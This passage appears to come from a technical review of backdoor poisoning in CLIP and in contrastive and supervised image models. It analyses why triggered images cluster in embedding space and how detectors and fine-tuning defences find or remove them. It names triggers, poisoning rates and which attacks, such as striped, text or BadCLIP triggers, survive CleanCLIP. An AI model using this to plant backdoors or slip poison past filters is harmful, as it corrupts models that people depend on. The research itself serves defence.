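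The argument does not directly apply to CLIP, because CLIP's captions link the trigger to the target even without truck-like pixels. Huang and colleagues tested CLIP with a ResNet-50 on BLTO's trigger, which was designed to merge with the target class in image-only training. SLOF separated the poisoned images with an AUC of 99.86 per cent, the same as for the fixed patch, so they were just as isolated. If uniformity acting on fixed triggers were the main cause of isolation in CLIP, BLTO's trigger should have been harder to detect.

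Wang and Isola also trained models directly on the two measures instead of the contrastive loss, and got comparable or better performance. A researcher could train CLIP this way with different weights on uniformity, and measure the k-dists of poisoned and clean images for each weight. If the difference between them did not change, that would mean uniformity does not control the isolation.

### A rare, strong direction in a linear model

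A simplified model shows how so few pairs could have a direction of their own. *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data* (Nakada, Gulluk et al., 2023) replaces the two neural networks with matrices: $G_1$ multiplies a list of image features, and $G_2$ multiplies a list of caption features. The paper shows that training then amounts to a singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance, a table of how strongly each image feature varies with each caption feature.

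A singular value decomposition breaks such a table into pairs of directions, one for images and one for captions. Each pair has a singular value, which measures how strongly its two directions vary together. With a simplified loss and a penalty of strength ρ that keeps the matrices from growing without limit, the best encoders satisfy

$$G_1^{\top}G_2 = \frac{1}{\rho}\sum_{j=1}^{r} c_j\, u_j v_j^{\top}$$

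where $c_j$ is the j-th largest singular value, $u_j$ and $v_j$ are its image and caption directions, and r is the length of the embedding. The model keeps the r strongest associations and drops the rest.

Nakada and colleagues did not study backdoors, but a small invented case shows what their theory implies. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of pairs show a banana and say so, and that the banana feature has strength 1 in both the image and the caption. Another 0.01 per cent are poisoned. Their images have a trigger feature of strength 10 and no banana, and their captions have the banana feature plus a template feature of strength 1. For features this rare, each covariance is approximately the share of pairs times the two strengths:

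| | "Banana" in the caption | Template wording |
|---|---|---|
| Banana in the image | 0.001 | 0 |
| Trigger in the image | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The trigger is ten times rarer than bananas but ten times stronger, so the two have equally large associations with the word "banana". The singular values of this table are about 0.0016 and 0.0006. If the model can represent only the first component, banana photos and triggered photos lie on the same line through the origin, but they separate if it can represent both. If we also assume that each singular value is split equally between the two encoders, the banana and trigger directions have a cosine similarity of 0.41.

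If the triggered photos also show ordinary things, such as streets or cats, each with strength 1 and present in 1 per cent of pairs, then under the same assumptions a triggered street photo and a triggered cat photo have a similarity of 0.93. A street photo and its triggered copy have a similarity of only 0.26. The linear model therefore places the triggered photos in a tight group, far from the original images and some distance from the target.

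This result depends on a strong trigger. With a strength of 1 instead of 10, the two triggered photos have a similarity of about 0.01, and the trigger hardly matters. "Strength" here means the size of a feature that the encoder can use, which need not match the number of pixels. The black-and-white patch is small, but it has the highest possible contrast and looks the same every time.

There is evidence against taking the linear theory literally. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poisoned images worked about equally well in small and large datasets. In the linear model, going from their smallest dataset to their largest would have cut the trigger's covariance 60-fold without changing the covariances of ordinary concepts.

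The real CLIP loss may be less sensitive to rarity. Nakada and colleagues show that with this loss, each pair's weight in the table depends on how the current model handles that pair, and the weights change during training. The gradient suggests that pairs for common concepts count for less as the model learns those concepts, because the pull toward the right caption is close to zero when that caption's share is close to 1. Rare pairs that the model still gets wrong should then have more influence.

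A blended trigger offers an easy test of the linear theory. Doubling the trigger's opacity doubles its strength in the image, so it should halve the lowest poisoning rate at which the model learns the backdoor. If that rate hardly changed, something other than the product of poisoning rate and trigger strength would be giving the trigger its own direction.

### How much of the embedding does the trigger control?

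A learned trigger can override most of an image's content. Bansal and colleagues added the blended trigger to 500 ImageNet photos and compared each photo's representation with that of its triggered copy. The average squared distance was 1.62 in the poisoned model (a cosine similarity of 0.19) and 0.4 in a model trained on clean data (a similarity of 0.80). The trigger changes the pixels equally in both cases, so the difference comes from training. In the poisoned model, a photo is only slightly more similar to its triggered copy than two unrelated clean photos are to each other in Carlini and Terzis's model.

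*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* also describes small triggers as causing disproportionately large shifts. It attributes these shifts to CLIP's reliance on similarity between embeddings rather than a classifier's outputs.

In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group, divided an image into a grid of 256 squares and covered the squares one by one in random order, computing the embedding after each step. A clean image's embedding changed gradually. A triggered image's embedding hardly moved at first, then jumped once the covered squares disabled the trigger, and afterwards changed much as a clean image's would.

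*BackdoorIDS* calls the first stage attention hijacking, where attention means how much each part of the image contributes to the encoder's output. In the paper's attention maps, the ordinary content contributes almost nothing while the trigger is active, whether the trigger is a patch or blended into the image. The sudden jump suggests that the trigger works like a switch. That would explain why triggered photos of different things cluster, but not why the cluster is far from clean images of the target.

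The image content still affects the embedding, however. If the trigger alone determined it, triggered images would have a similarity of 1, but Carlini and Terzis measured 0.78. Cognitive Distillation also gives conflicting results. If the trigger controlled the embedding, a small part of a triggered image should be enough to reproduce it. Huang and colleagues found that on the ResNet-50, poisoned images needed a larger part than clean ones, so they reversed the score. With the reversed score, the AUC for the patch was 97.17 per cent on the ResNet-50 but 8.40 per cent on the vision transformer, so only the transformer behaved as trigger dominance predicts.

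A backdoor can also work without triggered images collapsing into one group. *BadCLIP* (2023), which shares its name with the optimised-trigger attack mentioned earlier, plants a backdoor through prompt learning, in which the model learns the words around each category name as vectors. Those vectors depend on the image, so the trigger changes the text embedding as well as the image embedding. A t-SNE plot of ten ImageNet classes shows triggered images still separated by class. In ordinary CLIP, the caption's embedding does not depend on the image being classified, so the trigger can match an image to the target caption only by moving the image's embedding.

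A researcher could test how far the trigger dominates in CLIP by training a simple classifier to identify the original category from the embeddings of triggered images. If the classifier did as well as it does on clean images, the trigger would not be suppressing the content, and dominance could not explain the cluster.

### A shared direction or a separate region?

Work on a related kind of model suggests that a backdoor may move all images in the same direction, but triggered images further. *ProjLens* (2026) studies LLaVA-1.5, which connects an image encoder to a language model through a small network called a projector. The researchers fine-tuned only the projector, on data that was 10 per cent poisoned, and compared its output for each image before and after. They tested four backdoors, including one that makes the model refuse to answer.

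For each image, *ProjLens* used a singular value decomposition to find the main direction in which the output had shifted. The directions for clean and triggered images had a cosine similarity of 0.92 for the refusal backdoor and above 0.99 for the other three. For the refusal backdoor, the shared direction corresponded to words such as "I" and "m", which begin a typical refusal. The size of the shift differed between clean and triggered images, and its correlation with the length of the feature vector entering the projector was above 0.95. *ProjLens* proposes that the trigger changes these lengths, which pushes the output far enough to activate the backdoor.

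Clean images also moved part of the way. The probability that the refusal model assigned to a refusal on clean images rose from 13 to 51 per cent, although it still answered normally. Some of the shift shared by clean and triggered images may come from ordinary fine-tuning, since the baseline is the projector before it had learned the task.

This result applies to CLIP only by analogy. CLIP scales its final embeddings to length 1, so differences in length cannot distinguish images at that point, though they could matter in earlier layers. The poisoning rate was also 1,000 times the rate needed to backdoor CLIP with a patch, and *ProjLens* does not measure how crowded the neighbourhoods are.

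Still, a shared direction is compatible with an isolated cluster. Suppose that photos have content vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another and to the backdoor direction. Training adds 0.2 of the backdoor direction to every clean photo and 3 to every triggered one, then scales the results back to length 1. Any two triggered photos then have a similarity of 0.90, while a clean photo has a similarity of 0.50 to its own triggered copy and 0.19 to other triggered photos. The space between the groups is empty because a training image either has the trigger or doesn't, so none gets a shift between 0.2 and 3.

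Evidence from CLIP itself also suggests that the backdoor leaves a direction along which images move easily. In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) searched for small changes to 256 clean photos that would move their embeddings as far as possible, without using the trigger or the target. When the backdoor was spread over the whole image, these changes raised the probability of the target class by 30.61 percentage points. When it was a patch, an optimised patch raised the probability by 3.43 points, even though it was larger than the real trigger and in a different place.

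In both cases, the target gained more than any of the other 999 ImageNet classes. The effect depended on matching the kind of change to the encoder. The target gained only 0.03 points when a patch was used on the first encoder, and only 0.11 points when the whole image was changed for the second. Both attacks used optimised triggers on encoders that OpenAI had already trained, so the result may not hold for a simple patch learned during pretraining.

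Gradually fading in the trigger would help to distinguish a shared direction from a switch. A researcher could raise a blended trigger's opacity from zero in small steps and record each photo's embedding in a poisoned CLIP model. If a shared direction explains the cluster, the embeddings should move steadily along roughly the same path for every photo, and clean photos should already lie slightly closer to the target than they do in a clean model. If the trigger acts as a switch, the embeddings should stay near where they started and then jump, as in the masking experiment. If different photos ended up in different places, that would count against both explanations.

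## Do triggered images move close to the target's meaning?

A backdoor works if a triggered image is more similar to the attacker's caption, such as "a photo of a banana", than to the captions of other classes. The image doesn't have to be near clean banana photos or other sentences about bananas.

### Classified as a banana, but far from bananas

An invented example with unit vectors shows how this can happen. Take six directions at right angles to one another: B for the meaning "banana", C for the meaning "cat", F for the wording "a photo of a", G for a different wording, P for the look that clean banana photos share, and R for the trigger. The embeddings are:

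- "a photo of a banana": 0.8B + 0.6F
- "a photo of a cat": 0.8C + 0.6F
- "a curved yellow fruit", a paraphrase: 0.8B + 0.6G
- a clean banana photo: 0.4B + 0.7P + a remainder
- a triggered street photo: 0.3B + 0.3F + 0.8R + a remainder

The rest of each photo's vector is unique to that photo, lies at right angles to everything else, and brings the vector's length to 1. For example, the triggered photo's similarity to the banana caption is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.42.

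| Similarity to | Clean banana photo | Triggered street photo |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a banana" | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| "a photo of a cat" | 0 | 0.18 |
| "a curved yellow fruit" | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Another clean banana photo | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Another triggered photo | 0.12 | 0.82 |

The model classifies the triggered photo as a banana, and the photo is closer to the banana caption than a real banana photo is. But the triggered photo is 1.33 away from clean banana photos, which are 0.84 away from one another.

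Two images can match the same caption without being close to each other, because similarities between images and captions are low. An image with a similarity of 0.42 to a caption has only 18 per cent of its squared length in the caption's direction, and the rest can point in any direction perpendicular to the caption. Two images that both have this similarity to the caption can therefore have any similarity to each other from −0.65 to 1. In real models, the modality gap separates images from captions and so keeps their similarities low enough to allow this.

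### Paraphrases of the target caption

In *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*, Song, Zheng and colleagues report that triggered images are close to their predicted caption but far from other texts with the same meaning, which they call shallow matching. Clean images are close to both, which they call deep matching. Their detector, Subspace Detection, relies on this difference.

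The website Paper Notes summarises the method and experiments, and the details and figures below are second-hand from that summary. For each test image, the detector takes five steps:

1. Find the caption that the backdoored model predicts for the image.
2. Make variants of the caption by paraphrasing it, translating it and changing its font, and embed them all.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the few directions in which these text embeddings vary most. The flat surface that these directions span is the subspace, an approximation of where texts with this meaning lie.
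4. Start at the caption, move toward each variant and sample points beyond it. Keep the points that are about as similar to the caption as the variants are, and fit a bell-shaped distribution to them. Three rounds of this give a mixture of three distributions.
5. Draw n points $p_1, \dots, p_n$ from the mixture and compute their average distance from the image's embedding z:

$$D(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|z-p_i\|$$

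A large average marks the image as poisoned. The defender sets the threshold using a small set of clean images.

The fourth step enlarges a small difference. In the invented example, the triggered photo is 1.23 away from the paraphrase and the clean banana photo is 1.17 away, a gap of about 0.07. If we extend the line from caption to paraphrase by half its length, the distances from the new endpoint are 1.50 and 1.38, and the gap is 0.12.

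Song and colleagues took an openly available CLIP model with a ResNet-50 and poisoned it by training it further on 500,000 pairs from CC3M. They tested seven attacks: a patch, a blended image, the periodic signal, the WaNet warp, Carlini and Terzis's attack, BadCLIP with its optimised trigger, and TrojVQA. The method's average AUC was 92.2 per cent on ImageNet, 85.8 per cent on ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of objects) and 87.3 per cent on ImageNet-Sketch (drawings). On ImageNet, the AUC was 99.4 per cent for Carlini and Terzis's attack, 96.2 for the patch and 93.1 for WaNet. The method did less well against the periodic signal.

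Detectors that used only one kind of rewording were much weaker. On ImageNet, their average AUC was 68.6 per cent with paraphrases, 60.0 with font changes and 58.9 with translations. So triggered images only tend to be far from the paraphrases, and many are probably no farther from any one paraphrase than clean images are. The high AUCs depend on combining many variants and sampling beyond them.

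The direction of sampling matters as much. When Song and colleagues sampled on the opposite side of the caption, away from the variants, the AUC for WaNet fell to 24.6 per cent, so triggered images were now usually closer than clean ones. In the invented example, half a step in the opposite direction also puts the triggered photo closer, at 1.23 compared with 1.38 for the clean one. But for Carlini and Terzis's attack, the AUC was still 70.2 per cent on that side. Those triggered images may be farther from text about the target in general, not just from its paraphrases.

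### Changing the description of every class

Niu, He and colleagues changed the texts for all classes at once in *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (2025). The design and figures below come from their preprint, *BDetCLIP* (2024).

They asked GPT-4, a language model, for two kinds of text about each class. The first is a set of accurate descriptions, which for "goldfish" mention its colour, body shape and fins. The second is a random sentence of at most ten words, which they append to the usual caption. One example is "A photo of a goldfish" followed by a sentence about sunlight on a city street. The score of an image x adds up the differences between its similarities to the two kinds of text:

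$$\Omega(x) = \sum_{j}\left[\mathrm{sim}(z_x, \bar d_j) - \mathrm{sim}(z_x, r_j)\right]$$

Here $\bar d_j$ is the average embedding of the descriptions of class j, and $r_j$ is the embedding of the class's caption with the random sentence. Clean images tend to have higher scores than triggered ones, so the detector flags images with low scores. Niu and colleagues suggest that a trigger is a pattern of pixels with little meaning that a text could match, so changing the text hardly changes its similarity to a triggered image.

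The poisoned model was a pretrained ResNet-50 CLIP, trained further on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The table gives average AUCs (%) on ImageNet for patch and blended triggers, each with replaced and with unchanged captions. The other three detectors use only changes to the image: STRIP overlays other pictures, SCALE-UP amplifies pixel values, and TeCo applies corruptions such as blur and fog.

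| Target | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | BDetCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 42.1 | 71.6 | 94.5 | 96.4 |
| Banana | 45.9 | 74.3 | 89.0 | 94.6 |
| Basketball | 43.7 | 71.5 | 88.1 | 97.5 |

BDetCLIP also averaged 94.2 per cent with a vision transformer and 93.0 per cent on models trained from scratch on poisoned CC3M. The latter are closer to the models in which Huang and colleagues measured neighbourhoods. It reached only 69.4 per cent on BadCLIP. Longer random sentences also weakened it. In a test on the "ant" target, the AUC for the blended trigger fell from 88.7 to 64.4 per cent when the sentences had up to 30 words instead of 10. Niu and colleagues explain that so much irrelevant text changes the scores of triggered images too.

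The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Song and colleagues reword only the predicted caption and report that this breaks its match with the triggered image. Niu and colleagues add up changes over 1,000 classes, including the target, and report that changing the text hardly matters. If the differences for the other 999 classes each shift by 0.001, the score changes by about 1, which is 20 times the effect of a 0.05 shift for the target. A triggered image could therefore respond strongly to a new wording of "banana" and still have an unremarkable total.

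The formula also limits what we can infer about an image's meaning from a low score. For embeddings of length 1, cosine similarity is a dot product, so the score is the dot product of $z_x$ with a fixed vector that depends only on the texts. BDetCLIP therefore measures where each image lies along a single direction in the space. Triggered images tend to lie toward one end, possibly because their similarity changes little when the text changes, as Niu and colleagues propose, or because the trigger happens to shift their embeddings in that direction.

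Attack success rates show more directly how far the link to the target extends beyond the attacker's wording. When Niu and colleagues replaced the standard class captions with GPT-4's descriptions, most attacks still succeeded 75 to 96 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent or more before. So most triggered images were still closer to the target's description than to that of any other class. One exception was a clean-label patch attack on "banana", whose success rate fell from 97.4 to 0.4 per cent.

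This is consistent with shallow matching. In the invented example, the triggered photo's similarity to the banana text drops from 0.42 to 0.24 when the wording changes. If the cat caption changes to the new wording too, the photo's similarity to it drops from 0.18 to 0, so the photo still matches banana better than cat. The triggered photo has moved partly toward the meaning of "banana" and partly toward one way of phrasing it.

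### Before and after fine-tuning

When Bansal and colleagues compared 500 photos with their triggered copies, they also found that the poisoned model placed the copies in a cluster of their own. They then tried to undo the poisoning with CleanCLIP, which trains the model further on 100,000 clean pairs. CleanCLIP combines CLIP's usual loss with the second loss from their pretraining test, and applies that second loss to captions as well as images.

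The copies moved most of the way back, as the table shows for the blended trigger. Supervised fine-tuning of the image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photos had a similar effect.

| Model | Average squared distance from photo to triggered copy | Equivalent cosine similarity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 1.62 | 0.19 | 99.45% |
| After CleanCLIP | 0.57 | 0.72 | 9.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0% |
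| Trained on clean data | 0.4 | 0.80 | not given |

The distance between the triggered copies and their originals doesn't correspond exactly to the backdoor's strength. Supervised fine-tuning removed the backdoor more completely than CleanCLIP did, yet it left the copies farther from their originals. The last row shows that some distance would remain even without a backdoor.

Further training with CLIP's usual loss alone left the attack success rate at 99.0 per cent. Clean pairs contain no triggers, so they don't directly contradict the link between trigger and target. The second loss probably helps because it teaches the encoder to give an image a similar embedding after heavy alteration, and adding a trigger is one kind of alteration.

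Later work found that this depends on the trigger. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) replaced the usual random noise with structured patterns. CleanCLIP reduced the success rate of a noise patch from 99.2 to 14.2 per cent, but that of a striped patch only from 99.8 to 62.3 per cent. The text "Watermarked" laid over the image still worked 42.4 per cent of the time. Giving the second loss more weight barely lowered the success rate of the striped patch.

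Singh and colleagues suspect that CleanCLIP works against noise triggers because its random alterations already include something similar. When they added stripes to the alterations, CleanCLIP removed a blended striped trigger but still failed against the text trigger. They propose a method that doesn't require guessing the trigger. It pushes the embeddings of clean images and captions away from where the poisoned model put them, while the usual loss restores the match between images and captions. This reduced the text trigger's success rate to 18.1 per cent.

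BadCLIP is even more resistant, with a success rate of 90.2 per cent after CleanCLIP in Niu and colleagues' test. With triggers like these, most triggered images are still closest to the target caption after fine-tuning, so they cannot all have returned to the positions that match their content.

Bansal and colleagues measured the distance between a triggered photo and its original, but not its distance from clean photos of the target. Their t-SNE plots don't show that distance either, because they include only the 500 photos, drawn from different ImageNet classes, and their triggered copies. The triggered copies could form a separate cluster in such a plot even if they had moved in among images of the target.

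*Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) shows this clearly in text encoders for image generators. In its t-SNE plot, prompts with triggers form clusters apart from ordinary prompts, and the clean target prompts lie in those same clusters. The paper warns that the separation may be misleading, since t-SNE draws any dense group of points as a separate cluster.

### From captions to neighbours

The results from the two text-based detectors are consistent with triggered images being isolated, but they don't test this directly, because those detectors compare test images with text, whereas k-dist and SLOF compare training images with the embeddings around them.

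Distances to text put only a weak lower limit on the distance between images. By the triangle inequality, two images that are 1.50 and 1.38 away from the same point must be at least 0.12 apart, which is far less than the 0.84 between two clean banana photos in the invented example. The triggered photo was 1.33 away from a clean banana photo, but the two could be much closer together without changing their distances to that point.

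Song and colleagues' result is evidence against one alternative, that triggered images are thoroughly mixed with clean images of the target. If they were, they should be as close to the paraphrases as those clean images are. This evidence is limited because the clean test images come from all classes. Banana photos might generally lie farther from texts about bananas than dog photos do from texts about dogs, so triggered images could look unusual even if they sat among ordinary banana photos. Comparing them only with clean images that the model classifies as bananas would remove this problem.

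Triggered images outside the target's region are not necessarily in a sparse one. They could lie among clean photos of something else, such as chequered floors, and still be far from paraphrases about bananas. The clean-label result from Huang and colleagues is more direct evidence of isolation, because SLOF separated most of their patched photos from clean images on the ResNet-50 even though the photos showed bananas.

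The most direct test would use image embeddings alone. A researcher would measure the distance from each triggered photo to the nearest clean banana photos and compare it with the usual distance between clean banana photos. They could do this with the backdoored model that Huang and colleagues released, without training a new one.

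## Why do other kinds of training give a different picture?

Whether a model separates poisoned images from clean ones depends on how it is trained. Supervised learning, which trains on images with class labels, usually puts poisoned images in a separate cluster. Image-only contrastive learning, which uses neither labels nor captions, can mix them with clean images of the target class. CLIP's loss is also contrastive, but the way CLIP represents poisoned images is closer to supervised learning.

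### Separate clusters in supervised learning

A supervised classifier turns each image into a vector, and its last layer uses that vector to choose a class. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes a pattern called latent separability, in which the vectors of images labelled with the attacker's target class form two clusters, one poisoned and one clean, while those of any other class form one.

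They suggest two causes. To classify a cat image that contains the trigger as a truck, the model has to let the trigger outweigh all the cat features, so it learns a very strong signal that only poisoned images contain. The model may also learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to its main task, in which case training doesn't push it to give these cat images and real truck images similar vectors.

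Several detectors rely on this separation. Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues published in 2018, splits each class's vectors into two clusters and uses the silhouette score to measure how distinct they are. A point's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the other cluster. If a is 0.6 and b is 1.0, the score is 0.4. The defender treats a class with a high average score as suspicious and removes its smaller cluster, assuming that the attacker has poisoned less than half of the class.

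Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry published in the same year, looks for a direction instead of a cluster. For each class, it subtracts the average vector from each image's vector and finds the direction along which the results vary most. An image's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction, and the defender removes the images with the highest scores.

Qi and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and used 150 poisoned images per attack. The silhouette scores below compare the known poisoned images with the clean images of the target class.

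| Attack | Silhouette score | Poison found by activation clustering (%) | Poison found by spectral signatures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.47 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Blended image | 0.26 | 0.0 | 53.8 |
| ISSBA (trigger differs by image) | 0.39 | 0.0 | 63.5 |
| Dynamic (trigger differs by image) | 0.44 | 30.6 | 87.8 |
| TaCT (trigger works on one source class) | 0.29 | 33.1 | 62.9 |
| Clean-label | 0.40 | 33.3 | 94.4 |

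Samples poisoned by the clean-label attack separate from clean samples almost as well as those poisoned by the patch attack, so a wrong label isn't necessary for separation. But the clean-label attack also distorts its images to make their content harder to recognise, which may push them away from ordinary images of the class.

Activation clustering often misses clusters that exist. It has to flag the right class before it can remove anything. The percentages are averages over three runs, so a value of 33.3 probably means that the method found all the poison in one run and none in the other two.

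In supervised learning, poisoned samples are commonly separate from clean ones, but this is not guaranteed. Qi and colleagues designed poison that largely avoids separation. *FLARE* (2024) used t-SNE to compare layers of poisoned classifiers and found that the samples from some patch attacks were visibly separate only in certain layers, while those from a version of the WaNet warp were hardly separate in any.

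### Why these detectors need labels and enough poison

A short calculation shows what class labels contribute. If a share p of the images is poisoned, and the average representations of the poisoned and clean images are a distance D apart, the gap adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance along the line between those averages. Spectral signatures can pick out that line only if this added variance is roughly as large as the variance of the clean images along the direction in which they vary most.

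In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 150 poisoned images are about 3 per cent of the target class, so D must be about 6 times the clean images' standard deviation. Without labels, the defender would have to search all 50,000 images at once. The poison would then be only 0.3 per cent of the images, and D would have to be about 18 standard deviations. At CLIP's rate of 0.01 per cent, D would have to be 100 standard deviations. Pooling the classes also adds the differences between cats, trucks and ships to the clean variance, which makes the poison even harder to find.

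Activation clustering has the same difficulty. Splitting an unlabelled photo collection into two clusters would probably separate something like indoor scenes from outdoor ones.

CLIP's captions aren't class labels, so Huang and colleagues compared their outlier detectors only with methods that work without labels. They also couldn't compute local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) among images of the same class, as an earlier supervised defence had, so they used a random sample of the whole dataset.

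Captions could serve as rough labels, though. A defender could collect all pairs whose captions mention bananas and look for two clusters among their images. CC3M has at least 1,600 such pairs, so 230 patched images could make up as much as an eighth of the group. The defender would have to repeat this for every plausible target, and an attacker could avoid the obvious keyword, but the poison would again be a large enough share of the images for these detectors to work.

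### Mixing in image-only contrastive learning

Image-only contrastive learning aligns the representations of altered copies of each image, such as differently cropped or coloured versions. SimCLR and another common method, MoCo, also push different images apart, but BYOL doesn't.

Contrastive training on images alone uses no labels or captions that an attacker could change. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) describes CTRL, an attack that adds a trigger to images that already show the target class. The trigger is a faint periodic pattern in the colour channels that covers the whole image, so it survives cropping. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and 1 per cent of the images poisoned, CTRL succeeded 85.3 per cent of the time. A patch fixed in one corner succeeded 10.5 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing among ten classes.

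To find out where the triggered images lay in representation space, they added the trigger to 1,000 test images from all classes and looked up each one's 100 nearest neighbours among clean images. They defined the entanglement ratio as the share of these neighbours that belonged to the target class. As they made the trigger stronger, the ratio rose from 0 to 100 per cent and then fell back to 0.

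In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared contrastive with supervised learning on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. They used SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo for the contrastive training and poisoned 1 per cent of the training images. The poisoned images came from the target class in the contrastive runs and in most of the supervised ones, so their labels were correct.

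This study measures the entanglement ratio from the other side, starting from clean images of the target class:

$$\mathrm{ER}(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } x_i \text{ that belong to } c}{k}$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are 1,000 clean target images. Their neighbours come from a pool of 800 images from each class and 800 poisoned images, which count as a separate class. If poisoned and clean target images mix completely, the two groups should have equal ratios.

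For MoCo on CIFAR-100, poisoned images and clean target images each made up about 31 per cent of the neighbours. The pool has 101 groups of equal size, so choosing neighbours at random would give each group about 1 per cent. The other 99 classes averaged about 0.4 per cent each. In supervised learning, poisoned images made up about the same share as any unrelated class, even though most of the poisoned images really showed the target.

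There are two reasons to treat this measurement with caution. CIFAR-100 has only 600 images per class, fewer than the sample sizes require, and Li and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with this. The pool also contains equal numbers of poisoned and clean target images, while the CIFAR-10 training set, for example, has about nine clean target images for every poisoned one. The ratio therefore measures how close the two groups are, but not how often they would be neighbours in the training data.

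The mixing doesn't seem to depend on a particular trigger or encoder. It also appeared with a patch trigger, and with three encoders other than the ResNet-18 used in the main experiments. Activation clustering failed on CIFAR-10 even when the researchers gave it the true classes, because the poisoned class had a lower silhouette score than some clean classes.

### Why the image's own content has to survive

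The CTRL paper explains the mixing with a simplified model. Suppose that a triggered truck's vector is a blend of the truck's vector f(x) and the trigger's vector f(r), with weights 1 − α and α. Training raises the similarity between two altered copies of the triggered image, which is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^{\top}f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^{\top}f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^{\top}f(r^+) + f(r)^{\top}f(x^+)\right]$$

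where the plus sign marks the second copy. The last term rewards the encoder for making the trigger's vector similar to a truck's. Its weight, α(1 − α), is 0.25 when trigger and truck contribute equally, but only 0.09 when either contributes a tenth. A trigger that is too weak or too strong therefore gains little from being in a picture of a truck.

Li and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the average similarity between clean target images and triggered images of other classes. The limit is α − ε/(2(1 − α)), where ε is a small number that depends on the encoder. With ε at 0.1, the limit rises from 0.04 when α is 0.1 to about 0.55 when α is 0.78, then falls below zero when α is 0.95. The measured rise and fall of the entanglement ratio is better evidence, because the lower limit can fall without the similarity itself falling.

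The later study tested the same idea by measuring how much of an image's content its vector retains once the trigger is added. It estimated the mutual information (how much one vector reveals about another) between the vectors of 2,000 images and those of their triggered copies. In supervised learning, strengthening the trigger quickly reduced the mutual information to its minimum, while the attack success rate rose to about 100 per cent and stayed there, so the model needed only the trigger for the attack to succeed.

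In image-only learning, mutual information declined gradually as the trigger grew stronger. The success rate rose to 100 per cent and then dropped quickly, and the entanglement ratio followed a similar curve. Li and colleagues conclude that poisoned images need both the trigger, which ties them to one another, and their content, which ties them to the target class.

Patch triggers gave the same pattern. The table shows the success rates (%) that Li and colleagues measured for patches of different widths on images 32 pixels wide.

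| Patch width | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 9.8 | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| 5 pixels | 57.0 | 34.6 | 45.6 |
| 10 pixels | 0.1 | 65.6 | 64.3 |
| 15 pixels | 0.0 | 2.0 | 18.1 |
| 20 pixels | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With the largest patches, the model put almost no triggered images in the target class, far fewer than random guessing would. The patches must have moved the images somewhere else, perhaps into a region of their own. In CLIP, an image in such a region can still match the attacker's caption, so the attack can succeed. In image-only learning, an attack that moves images there fails, so researchers who study successful attacks will mostly see mixing.

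This may also explain an apparent conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that CTRL's triggered images did not come close to the target class. In their experiments, CTRL succeeded only 32 per cent of the time.

### A tight cluster inside the target class

Poisoned images can mix with the target class and still be close to one another. Li and colleagues used a SimCLR model trained on CIFAR-10 to compute average distances within and between groups of images, then rescaled them. The average distance between triggered images was 0.0, the lowest value on the scale, while the average within each clean class was at least 0.56.

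A simple geometric example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose every clean truck image lies at distance 1 from the centre of its class, each in an independent direction. Any two of these images are then 1.41 apart, but each is only 1 from the centre. If a tight group of triggered images sat at the centre, they would be the nearest neighbours of every clean truck image. The entanglement ratio for poisoned images would be 100 per cent, even though each triggered image's nearest neighbours would also be triggered.

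A triggered image at that centre would not look isolated in a small random sample. If no other triggered images were nearby, its nearest neighbours would be trucks at distance 1, closer than trucks usually are to one another, so its k-dist would be low. CLIP's poisoned images also seem to form a tight cluster, but that cluster is far from the clean images.

Li and colleagues based a defence on this tightness. It removes the densest groups of training images, whereas a defence for CLIP would remove outliers. They found these groups with DBSCAN, an algorithm that builds clusters around points with a minimum number of neighbours within a set distance, and then retrained SimCLR on the remaining CIFAR-10 images. Without filtering, the attack at the 1 per cent rate succeeded 98.3 per cent of the time.

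| Poisoning rate | Minimum neighbours | Poison removed (%) | Clean images removed (%) | Attack success after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6 | 10.2 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1 | 0.4 | 43.8 |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8 | 0.4 | 59.8 |

The filter finds most of the poisoned images, but the few it misses can be enough for the attack to work. At 5 per cent poisoning, the stricter setting left only about 55 of 2,500 poisoned images, and the backdoor still worked more than half the time. OPTICS, a related algorithm that is less sensitive to its settings, found 99.6 per cent of the poisoned images at 1 per cent poisoning without removing any clean ones. It took an hour and a half, compared with about ten seconds for DBSCAN.

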